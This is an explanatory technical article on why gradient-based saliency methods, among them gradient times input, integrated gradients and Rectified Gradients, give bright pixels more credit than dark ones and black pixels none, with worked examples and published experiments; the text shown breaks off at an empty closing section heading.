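# Why gradient-based saliency maps favour bright pixels, and the proposed remedies

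## Saliency maps and attribution scores for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a digital image and outputs a number for each category on a fixed list, such as "killer whale" or "goldfinch". A saliency map is a second image that displays one importance number for each pixel of the first. Engineers use these maps to find out what a network relies on and to debug it. In medicine, a map can show an eye specialist which spots on a retina photograph influenced a network's diagnosis.

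Many common methods for making these maps multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value or by its distance from a reference colour. As a result, bright pixels tend to get higher scores than dark ones, and a pixel of exactly the reference colour gets a score of zero, even if the classifier depends on it.

### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each number runs from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255. On the second scale, black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (1, 1, 1). The network in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers per image. Some networks use a shifted scale. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained theirs on zero-centred images,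 where 0 stands for an average colour instead of black. The choice of scale affects any method that multiplies by the encoded value.

The network uses these numbers to compute a class score for every category. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of the field, that the term "class score" covers two versions of the output. The first is the raw score S, which can be any number. The second is a probability, which a final step called the softmax computes by raising e to the power of each raw score and dividing by the sum of the results over all classes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score, because a class's probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same.

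### What the gradient says about a pixel

The gradient of a class score has one entry for every number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the entry for a pixel's red channel is −0.5, then raising the red value by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.005. Standard software calculates all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network, which takes little computation.

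Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of the gradient with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Each pixel's weight is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, and the size of the weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image, a linear function with the gradient entries as weights approximates it. The plain gradient map shows the magnitudes of these entries, so a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would change the score a lot.

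Such maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to mark pixels that probably belonged to the object or to the background, ran colour segmentation from those marks, and drew a box around the resulting object region. They added the segmentation because a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object. In a 2013 localisation contest, the boxes failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The winner had been trained on images with the objects' locations marked, while their network had not.

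However, a class score can be sensitive to a pixel that is not evidence for the class. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels to show more of the rooster would probably raise the "rooster" score, so a gradient map would highlight the flowers even though they are not evidence of a rooster.

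A pixel's sensitivity is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and its contribution is how much of the score it accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with money. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so new money should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for only $10,000, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more.

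In this example, contribution is a rate times the amount invested, measured from a baseline of investing nothing. That baseline is uncontroversial for money, but applying the same calculation to pixels requires choosing which colour counts as nothing.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so a method's formula is a better guide than its name to whether it measures sensitivity or contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, makes the same distinction but reserves "saliency" for contribution, while the original "saliency maps" of Simonyan and colleagues measure sensitivity.

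### Gradient times input

Gradient times input applies the investment calculation to pixels:

attribution of pixel value i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the encoded value and ∂S/∂xᵢ is its entry in the gradient. An attribution is a signed share of the class score, or of a change in that score. Multiplying a value of 0.8 by a gradient of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.4. If the gradient is −0.5 instead, the attribution is −0.4, which counts as evidence against the class.

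In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved saliency maps. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, which assumes that the gradient at the actual image stays constant all the way to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but may be badly off for a deep network.

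A map can look sharper without being more accurate. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad*, a paper on reducing visual noise in gradient maps, that when the gradient is multiplied by the image, the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

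The straight-line estimate fails where the score has levelled off, which is called saturation. For example, a classifier whose only input is a single pixel value x might have the score f(x) = min(x, 0.2), which rises with x until x reaches 0.2 and then stays constant. At x = 1 the plain gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the pixel accounts for the whole score of 0.2.

Real networks behave much like the toy example. Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and recorded the score of the top class as they scaled each photograph from black to its actual brightness. The score levelled off for every image, and for most it had done so by the time the image reached about a fifth of its full brightness. The scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax alone cannot be the cause.

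They also showed that saturation can make a map misleading. For a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is good evidence that the gradient had highlighted regions the network did not need. It is only one image, but they found similar failures in others.

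Their remedy was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a whole series of images. The series starts at a reference image (or baseline), which stands for "nothing present", and runs in a straight line to the actual image. In the standard form, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), the attribution of pixel value i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

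where x is the image, x′ is the reference image and α runs from 0 to 1. With a black reference, α = 0.5 gives the photograph at half brightness. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the pixel's distance from its reference value. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%.

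For f(x) = min(x, 0.2), with 0 as the reference and x = 1, the slope is 1 over the first fifth of the path and 0 over the rest. The average slope is 0.2 and the distance is 1, so the pixel receives their product, 0.2, which is the full value of f(1).

That agreement is no accident. Integrated gradients has a property that its inventors call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the score of the image minus the score of the reference image. This is because each tiny step along the path changes the score by the sum, over all pixel values, of gradient times step, and the method adds each of those terms to the attribution of its own pixel. A black image usually has a score near zero, so with a black reference the attributions add up to nearly the whole score of the image. Gradient times input does not guarantee a correct total, and in the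 toy example its attributions add up to 0 instead of 0.2.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that there are as many unknown attributions as input values and only one score for them to match, so infinitely many solutions fit. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example in which two reasonable methods disagree. Let the score be min(x₁, x₂), with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time and averages over every order, credits each input with a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

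Integration does not solve saturation entirely, either. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports that stretches of the path where the output hardly changes can still have a substantial effect on the final attributions. This can happen because large positive and negative contributions from different pixels can cancel in the output while still affecting each pixel's attribution. A variant that discards the flat stretches was more faithful to the model and less sensitive to noise on ImageNet networks.

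### From numbers to a picture

A method that scores every colour channel produces three numbers per pixel, which can be positive or negative, but a grey-scale map shows only one brightness per pixel. Converting the scores to brightness involves choices that a reader of the finished map rarely sees.

The channels have to become one number first. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three, and Sundararajan and colleagues in 2016 added up the absolute values. Shrikumar and colleagues added the signed scores. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on the choice of reference image, adds the signed scores and then takes the absolute value of the sum. A pixel with channel scores of +3, −4 and −1 comes out differently each time:

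| Rule | Result | Sign of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 4 | lost |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | lost |
| Signed sum | −2 | kept |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | 2 | lost |

Adding a pixel's signed scores across channels keeps the sign of the total, but scores with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a pixel with channel scores of +3, −3 and 0 gets a total of 0, so it doesn't show up on the map.

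Whether to drop the sign of the gradient depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign there depends on context. A ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is white on a dark one. For handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. For example, a retina map in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* showed positive attributions in green and negative ones in red, and the rims of the lesions came out positive while their interiors came out negative. Absolute values would have made both bright. Some displays go further and mask negative scores, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in their comparison of methods.

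Smilkov and colleagues then clip the scores at the 99th percentile, because a handful of pixels usually score far above the rest, and the map can turn out almost entirely black if the highest score sets the scale. In a clipped map of 224 by 224 pixels, about 500 pixels share the maximum brightness, regardless of differences in their scores. Clipping is usually applied to absolute values, so it removes no further information about sign.

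Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the pixels of the original photograph by their scores instead of drawing a separate grey map, so that important parts of the photograph stay visible and the rest fades. A black pixel multiplied by any score is still black, so the picture cannot show it as important even when its score is high. This limitation comes only from the display and is separate from how the method computes the scores.

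### The killer whale

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that correctly classifies more than 80% of ImageNet's validation images into 1,000 categories. The network correctly identifies a killer whale in one test photograph with high confidence, but the saliency map does not highlight the black parts of the animal.

With a black reference image, a purely black pixel has xᵢ = 0 and x′ᵢ = 0 in every channel. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is therefore 0, and so is the attribution, however large the gradients along the path. The map would be dark over the whale's black skin whether that skin determined the classification or the network ignored it.

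## Why multiplying by the pixel value favours bright pixels

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value has two effects. A pixel's credit tends to grow with its value, and a pixel encoded as 0 always gets zero credit, however steep the gradient. The killer whale's skin gets no credit because it is exactly black. Dark grey skin would get some credit on the same map, though probably less than the white patch behind the whale's eye.

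### The graded effect

Under gradient times input, the size of an attribution is |xᵢ| × |gᵢ|, where gᵢ is short for the gradient entry ∂S/∂xᵢ. Suppose that gradient size has nothing to do with brightness, so that dark and bright pixels have gradients of the same average size. Then, among all pixels with the value v,

average of |xᵢ gᵢ| = v × average of |gᵢ|

The average gradient size is the same at every brightness, so the average attribution is proportional to the pixel value v. A pixel at 200 on the 0-to-255 scale gets, on average, five times the attribution of a pixel at 40. If the average gradient size is 0.1 and pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two attributions average about 0.078 and 0.016.

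The calculation uses absolute values because gradients can be positive or negative. If positive and negative gradients cancel on average, the signed attributions average zero at every brightness, but their spread is five times as wide at a pixel value of 200 as at 40. A map of absolute values shows this wider spread as a brighter region.

Bright pixels score higher on average, but a dark pixel can still score higher than a bright one if its gradient is large enough. A pixel with a value of 40 scores higher than one with a value of 200 if its gradient is more than five times as large. For a nearly black pixel with a value of 5 to score higher than a white one (255), its gradient must be more than 51 times as large.

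The assumption about gradients may also be wrong for a particular network. If the score depended on the logarithm of a pixel's value x, the gradient would be 1/x and its product with x would be 1 at every brightness, so the map would no longer favour brighter pixels. If a network has learned to rely more on bright pixels, that preference adds to the effect of the multiplication. The strength of the tendency therefore has to be measured for each network.

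*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, describes the multiplication as a model-independent filter that may reduce noise. The filter is the photograph itself, so it dims the map wherever the photograph is dark, by the same factor for every network and class.

Colour also matters, because the multiplication happens separately in each channel. A white pixel can receive attribution through all three channels, but a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), can receive it only through the red one. Its green and blue channels contribute nothing to its total, even if the network depends on the absence of those colours.

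### The absolute effect

A pixel with value 0 gets zero saliency whatever its gradient gᵢ, since 0 × gᵢ = 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the product of gradient and pixel value never highlights the ball.

Raising every black pixel by one grey level would mean that these pixels no longer always get zero credit. The map would hardly change, though, because each would still get only 1/255 of the credit of a white pixel with the same gradient.

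The same zero appears in other methods, such as Rectified Gradients, which discards small values as it carries the gradient back through the network's layers and then multiplies the result by the input. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the method's failure to highlight dark areas to that final multiplication. When they removed the multiplication but still discarded small values, dark areas could get credit again, so discarding small values was not the cause.

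Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to weight times value, so an input of 0 gets no share. Wang and colleagues note that this form equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, if one ignores adjustments for numerical stability.

### Where the factor in integrated gradients comes from

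Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the image with an average gradient, but it keeps a factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that this factor comes from differentiating the path. On the straight path from the reference image x′ to the image x, the value of pixel i at stage α is

γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

By the chain rule, the class score changes along the path at the rate

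dS/dα = Σᵢ (∂S/∂γᵢ) × (dγᵢ/dα) = Σᵢ (∂S/∂γᵢ) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Each term in the sum multiplies how sensitive the score is to a pixel by how fast that pixel's value is changing. On a straight path, each pixel's value changes at a constant rate, equal to the difference between its final and starting values. That difference therefore comes out of the integral as a constant factor, and the remaining integral is the average gradient along the path.

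Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient along the path by the pixel's difference from the reference. With a black reference encoded as 0, this difference is the pixel's value xᵢ, the same factor as in gradient times input. If the average gradient is unrelated to brightness, a pixel's credit is therefore proportional to its value on average. A black pixel, like those in the whale's skin, stays at 0 along the whole path and gets no credit.

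A curved path would not help as long as each pixel only moves towards its final value. Sundararajan and colleagues define a family of methods that integrate gradients along such paths, and in all of them a pixel that starts and ends at the same value has a speed of 0 throughout. A path could avoid this only by moving the pixel away from its value and back again.

### When the two methods give the same answer

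For some networks, the average gradient equals the gradient at the image, so the two methods produce identical maps. Whether this happens depends on the network's bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. The result usually goes through a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

Without bias terms, halving every pixel value halves every weighted sum in the first layer. The same units stay positive, so their outputs halve as well, and the same happens in each later layer until the raw class score has halved. In symbols, S(αx) = αS(x) for every α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from the all-zero image, and its average is the gradient at the image:

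IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proved this equality, which Ancona and colleagues had found for linear models. It also proved, more generally, that if scaling the input by α scales the score by αᵏ, integrated gradients equals the product divided by k. For the score x², for example, k is 2. The product is x × 2x = 2x², so integrated gradients gives x², the whole score.

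The result was tested on three well-known image networks, each trained on ImageNet once with bias terms and once without. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last column shows the mean relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

| Network | Bias terms | Top-5 accuracy | Difference between the methods |
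|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 79.21% | 79.0% |
| AlexNet | no | 78.54% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | yes | 90.44% | 97.8% |
| VGG16 | no | 90.25% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 92.56% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 91.12% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from replacing the integral with a sum. For ordinary networks, the two methods disagree widely, but only because the gradient part of the formula differs. Both multiply that part by xᵢ, so a pixel encoded as 0 gets 0 from both.

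Removing a network's bias terms prevents saturation on the path from the zero image, but it does not address the preference for bright pixels. Without bias terms, the raw score grows in exact proportion to α, so one gradient calculation can replace hundreds. Hesse and colleagues themselves warn that a zero reference tends to give lower scores to features closer to zero, which can mislead.

### Four pixels and a constant

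A very small classifier shows where the credit for a black pixel goes. Its image has four pixels, each running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its class score is

f(x) = 4 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

The score rises as the image gets darker. An all-black image scores 4 and an all-white image scores 0. The image (0, 0, 1, 1), with two black pixels and two white ones, scores 2.

The gradient is −1 for every pixel, so the four matter equally to the score. Gradient times input gives

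(0, 0, −1, −1)

The white pixels get −1 each, which is reasonable, since turning one of them black would raise the classifier's score from 2 to 3. The black pixels get 0, although turning one of them white would lower the score from 2 to 1. A map that hides negative values would be blank, and a map of absolute values would highlight only the two white pixels, even though the classifier detects dark ones.

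The attributions add up to −2, while the score is 2. The difference of 4 is the constant in the formula, which contains all the evidence from darkness but isn't attributed to any pixel. Since f is linear, integrated gradients with a black reference gives the same four attributions. They satisfy completeness because their sum, −2, equals the image's score of 2 minus the black reference's score of 4. The black reference already has the highest score the classifier can give, and the image's two white pixels reduce that score.

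The arithmetic carries over to deep networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the raw score of any ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂S/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient times input. The second multiplies each bias term bⱼ by the score's gradient with respect to it. In the four-pixel example, the only bias term is 4 and its gradient is 1, so the two sums are −2 and 4. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is the size of a computer's rounding errors.

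A unit deep inside a network can detect darkness in the same way as the toy classifier. Its input weights are negative and its bias term is positive, so it is active when its inputs are low. Over a black region, its whole output comes from the bias term. A large network contains many such constants, and some are not listed among its bias terms. For example, many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a running average from the values inside the network. Srinivas and Fleuret count these averages as implicit bias terms and report that they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

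The second sum can be split across several layers. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) splits VGG-16's "gazelle" score this way, with a separate contribution from each layer's bias terms. A map of gradient times input omits all of these bias contributions.

It would be wrong to conclude that bias terms cause the problem, because a black pixel gets nothing even when there are none. Consider a second score, which compares the two halves of the image:

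h(x) = (x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ + x₂)

For the image (0, 0, 1, 1) this score is also 2. The gradient is (−1, −1, 1, 1), and gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which adds up to the full score. Turning a black pixel white lowers the score by 1, as does turning a white pixel black. The classifier depends on the contrast between the two halves, but gradient times input attributes the whole score to the bright half. Attributions can therefore add up to the correct total even when the method overlooks dark pixels that affect the score.

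### "Bright" means far from the encoded zero

So far 0 has meant black, but many networks use a scale where 0 is a different colour. The product favours pixels whose encoded values are far from 0, and a pixel encoded as 0 gets no credit, however the classifier uses it.

Dividing pixel values by 255 leaves zero at black, but subtracting a constant moves it. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, zero corresponds to an original value of 127.5, which is mid-grey. Black and white are both 0.5 away from zero and get equal credit on average. The pixels at 40 and 200 from the earlier calculation become −0.34 and 0.28, so the darker one now gets about a fifth more credit. Brocki and Chung point out that such scaling only moves the bias to a different colour, and they demonstrate this with photographs of great grey owls.

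Another common step is to subtract the average colour of the training images, as Simonyan and colleagues did. The blind value is then that average colour, with a separate value for each channel. Many pipelines also divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. With an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −1.8, white becomes 2.2, and a pixel at 0.5 becomes 0.2. Multiplying by these values favours white slightly over black, and both strongly over mid-tones.

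The four-pixel classifier shows how much the result depends on this choice. The table shows gradient times input for the same image on three scales. The constant in the formula changes with the scale so that every picture keeps the same score, and the gradient is −1 throughout.

| Scale, black to white | Encoded image | Gradient times input | Sum | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, −1, −1) | −2 | 4 |
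| −0.5 to 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| −1 to 0 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The sum and the constant always add up to the score of 2, but the credit shifts from one pair of pixels to the other. On the first scale, the white pixels count against the class and the black pixels get no credit. On the last scale, the black pixels supply the entire score. On the middle scale, both pairs get credit, with signs that match the classifier's preference for darkness, but a mid-grey pixel would get none.

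The usual advice for integrated gradients is to use a black image as the reference. If the network expects normalised input, the black image must go through the same normalisation as the photograph. In the example above, every entry in its tensor (an array of numbers) would then be −1.8. Filling the tensor with zeros, the obvious way to code a black image, would produce a uniform image of the average colour, and the blind value would be that colour instead of black.

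The usual check, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend to developers, is for completeness. It does not catch a reference image chosen by accident, because completeness holds for any reference image. A better test is to convert the reference back to ordinary colours and look at it.

### The same network on two scales

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the dependence on the encoded zero in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Their second took the same images with values from −1 for black to 0 for white.

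They did not train the second network separately. They copied the first and changed only the bias terms in its first layer. If w is the list of a unit's weights, b₁ its original bias term and m the shift in the input (here −1 for every pixel), the new bias term is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

The first layer's output is the same as before, so every later layer receives the same numbers. The two networks therefore give the same scores for every picture, and both were right 98.3% of the time. Their gradients are also identical, so any difference between their saliency maps must come from the method that made the maps.

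The plain gradient maps were the same for both networks, but the maps from gradient times input differed. On the first scale, the black background has the value 0, so only the strokes of the digit can get credit. On the second, the white strokes have the value 0, so only pixels that are not fully white can get credit.

Whether integrated gradients produced the same maps for both networks depended on the reference. The maps differed when the reference was a vector of zeros, because zero stands for black on the first network's scale and white on the second's. They matched when the reference was a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so the distance from black to any pixel is the same in both.

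The result follows algebraically for any network whose first layer has bias terms that can absorb the shift. The maps illustrate it for one small network and a simple dataset.

A further test is easier to dispute. Kindermans and colleagues shifted each pixel by a different amount, in the pattern of a checkered box, and again adjusted the bias terms to cancel the shift. The pattern appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with every reference they tried, including the black one. They went on to design a shift from a hand-drawn cat, to show that someone could choose in advance what the map of a given digit would display. For gradient times input the recipe is simple. If the map should show the value sᵢ at pixel i, the shift must be

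mᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ

wherever the gradient gᵢ is not 0, since (xᵢ + mᵢ) × gᵢ is then sᵢ.

The objection is strong for gradient times input, because the product contains no reference that could move with the shift, so the unwanted pattern appears in the map. For integrated gradients, the result depends on which image counts as black after the shift. Kindermans and colleagues used a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, which no longer corresponds to a black picture on the shifted scale. If they had used a black picture with the same checkered shift as the digit, every distance, and so every attribution, would have stayed the same. The reference still has to be chosen carefully, because a pipeline that subtracts an average image, instead of a single average colour, also shifts each pixel by a different amount.

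### Shifts and changes of unit

Kindermans and colleagues proposed that saliency methods should satisfy input invariance, meaning that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. The plain gradient passes their test because adding a constant to the pixel values doesn't change it, but it fails a different test that multiplies the pixel values by a constant.

Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 makes each gradient entry 255 times smaller, because one unit is now 1/255 of the brightness change it was before. Each pixel value becomes 255 times larger, so the product of gradient and pixel value stays the same.

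Scaling all channels by the same factor usually does little harm to a plain gradient map, because the display rescales the values. Scaling each channel by a different factor can distort the map. Suppose the score has a gradient of 1 with respect to both red and blue, and normalisation divides red by 0.2 and blue by 0.4. The gradients with respect to the normalised values are then 0.2 for red and 0.4 for blue, so blue appears to matter twice as much as red.

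A temperature example shows more easily what a method must do to pass both tests, because Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different units. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius. The reading is 10 °C (50 °F) and the reference is 0 °C (32 °F). One degree Celsius is 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, so the gradient per degree Fahrenheit is 2/1.8, or about 1.11.

| Method | In Celsius | In Fahrenheit |
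|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1.11 |
| Gradient times input | 10 × 2 = 20 | 50 × 1.11 ≈ 56 |
| Gradient times distance from the reference | 10 × 2 = 20 | 18 × 1.11 = 20 |

The attribution is the same on both thermometers only if the gradient is multiplied by the distance from a reference. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) requires this property, called affine scale invariance, of attribution methods: a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or unit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) specifies that the input and the reference are shifted and rescaled together, and the model is changed to match.

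In each pixel comparison, the network has changed to compensate, so its scores are the same as before.

| Method | After adding a constant to pixel values | After multiplying them by a constant | Blind value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | different | none |
| Gradient times input | different | same | the colour encoded as 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference always all zeros | different | same | the colour encoded as 0 |
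| Integrated gradients, reference converted with the image | same | same | the colour of the reference |

Only the last method does not depend on how the image happens to be encoded, which is an advantage over gradient times input. However, it does not help with the whale, because converting the reference along with the image ties the blind value to a colour instead of a number. If that colour is black, a black pixel gets zero on every scale.

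## What goes missing from explanations of real classifiers

A method gives zero credit to any pixel at its blind value, even when the network relies on that pixel. Brocki and Chung looked for cases of this with Rectified Gradients, and found that black squares and sunglasses dropped out of its maps and that grey owls faded. Other researchers noticed similar gaps in maps from integrated gradients.

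### How Rectified Gradients works

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed Rectified Gradients to remove the speckle from plain gradient maps. They attribute the speckle to irrelevant features, such as background texture, that a network fails to filter out as it computes the score from the pixels. To show that a gradient map can highlight useless pixels, they put a patch of random values over the upper-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the trained network's gradients there were not zero.

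Their method changes how the gradient travels back through the network. At each ReLU unit, it multiplies the unit's output by the gradient that has arrived there, and it passes the gradient on only if the product is large enough:

Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ if aₗ × Rₗ₊₁ > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here aₗ is the unit's output, Rₗ₊₁ is the gradient arriving from the layers above, and τ is the threshold. Kim and colleagues set τ separately for each layer. In most of their comparisons, they set it at the 98th percentile of the products, so only about 2% of the units pass the gradient on. The method then multiplies the gradient that reaches the pixels by the pixel values and replaces negative results with zero.

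They justify the product with a toy score, a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, where the four units output 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Unit | Output | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If only one unit can pass on its gradient, the rule picks unit 2, which adds the most to the score. A rule based on the gradient alone would pick unit 4. Kim and colleagues consider that a mistake because unit 4 has an output of 0 and so adds nothing to the score.

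This makes sense inside the network, since an output of 0 means the unit is inactive. But at the last step, the method applies the same multiplication to pixels, where 0 is a colour. Kim and colleagues offer no separate argument for that step and do not discuss dark pixels. They drew some maps without the cut at zero to check whether their maps looked clean only because of it, but they kept the multiplication in every version.

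Setting negative values to zero also removes some evidence from pixels that are dark but not black. Where darkness supports the class, as in the four-pixel example, the gradient is negative. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the product of gradient and pixel value for a dark grey pixel is then a small negative number, which becomes zero.

### Black squares on photographs

For their main experiment, Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and placed a black square on a random 2,000 of them. They trained a network with three convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, to tell the two groups apart. It classified 99.8% of the test images correctly. Because the selection was random, nothing else in the photographs could have helped the network.

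Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero. When Brocki and Chung dropped the final multiplication, the square stood out from its surroundings.

The zeros alone prove little, because multiplying by 0 would have produced them for any network. The experiment is useful because the classifier demonstrably depends on a black region. Brocki and Chung expected the map to highlight the whole square because only the square is relevant to the task. This assumes that the network uses the whole square. A network with small filters might instead recognise the straight edges and corners and ignore the middle, in which case an accurate map would show a thin frame. Brocki and Chung report no test that could distinguish these cases, such as showing the network a hollow square or one with blurred edges.

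A weaker conclusion holds either way. Two copies of a photograph, one with the square and one without, differ only inside the square, so a network that tells them apart must respond to at least some of the pixels there, even if only those in the outermost rows. A map with zeros throughout the square misses all of these pixels. If the network does look for edges, the map attributes the square's edges entirely to the brighter pixels just outside it.

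Because the black square is known to be relevant, a test that uses it can also reveal when a method fails to give credit where it should. Kim and colleagues' random patch was known to be irrelevant, so it could reveal only credit given by mistake. Rectified Gradients gave the patch little credit compared with other methods, and one version of it, with an adjustment that smooths the map, gave the least of all. But a method that gave no credit to anything would get a perfect result on that test.

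### Sunglasses and owls

Brocki and Chung's other two studies use more natural images. In one, they explain a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Such a network has no class score, so they use a concept score. It measures how closely an image's list of numbers resembles a list that represents some property, here "eyeglasses", which includes sunglasses. They then compute the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels, in place of the gradient of a class score.

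The images came from CelebA, a large collection of face photographs labelled by attribute. On faces with sunglasses, Rectified Gradients highlighted the area around the glasses and left the dark lenses blank. Without the multiplication by the input, the lenses got higher scores.

The study with great grey owls used ResNet-50 and pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, so the blind value was mid-grey, close to the colour of the birds' plumage. On this scale, a feather pixel with an original value of 140 becomes about 0.05, and a snow pixel at 250 becomes about 0.48. With equal gradients, the feather pixel gets roughly a tenth of the snow pixel's credit. Brocki and Chung report that the saliency maps showed the owls better after they removed the multiplication.

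These two studies are weaker evidence than the black squares, because they consist of a few example pictures. The accompanying scatter plots show low saliency wherever the pixel value is near zero, but multiplying by the pixel value guarantees that pattern. No independent evidence shows that the lenses or the grey feathers determined the score. The autoencoder might recognise glasses by their frames, and ResNet-50 might recognise an owl by its eyes. Brocki and Chung warn that visual inspection can mislead, yet here they judge a map better when it highlights what a person would expect.

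They also anticipate the defence that the multiplication gives less noisy maps when the object happens to be bright, and answer that such knowledge about the object should go into the model. They add that a noisy map may be accurate, since a network might base its decision on a few scattered pixels. Anyone who wants a smoother picture can smooth the map afterwards, in a separate step that readers can see.

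### Black objects under integrated gradients

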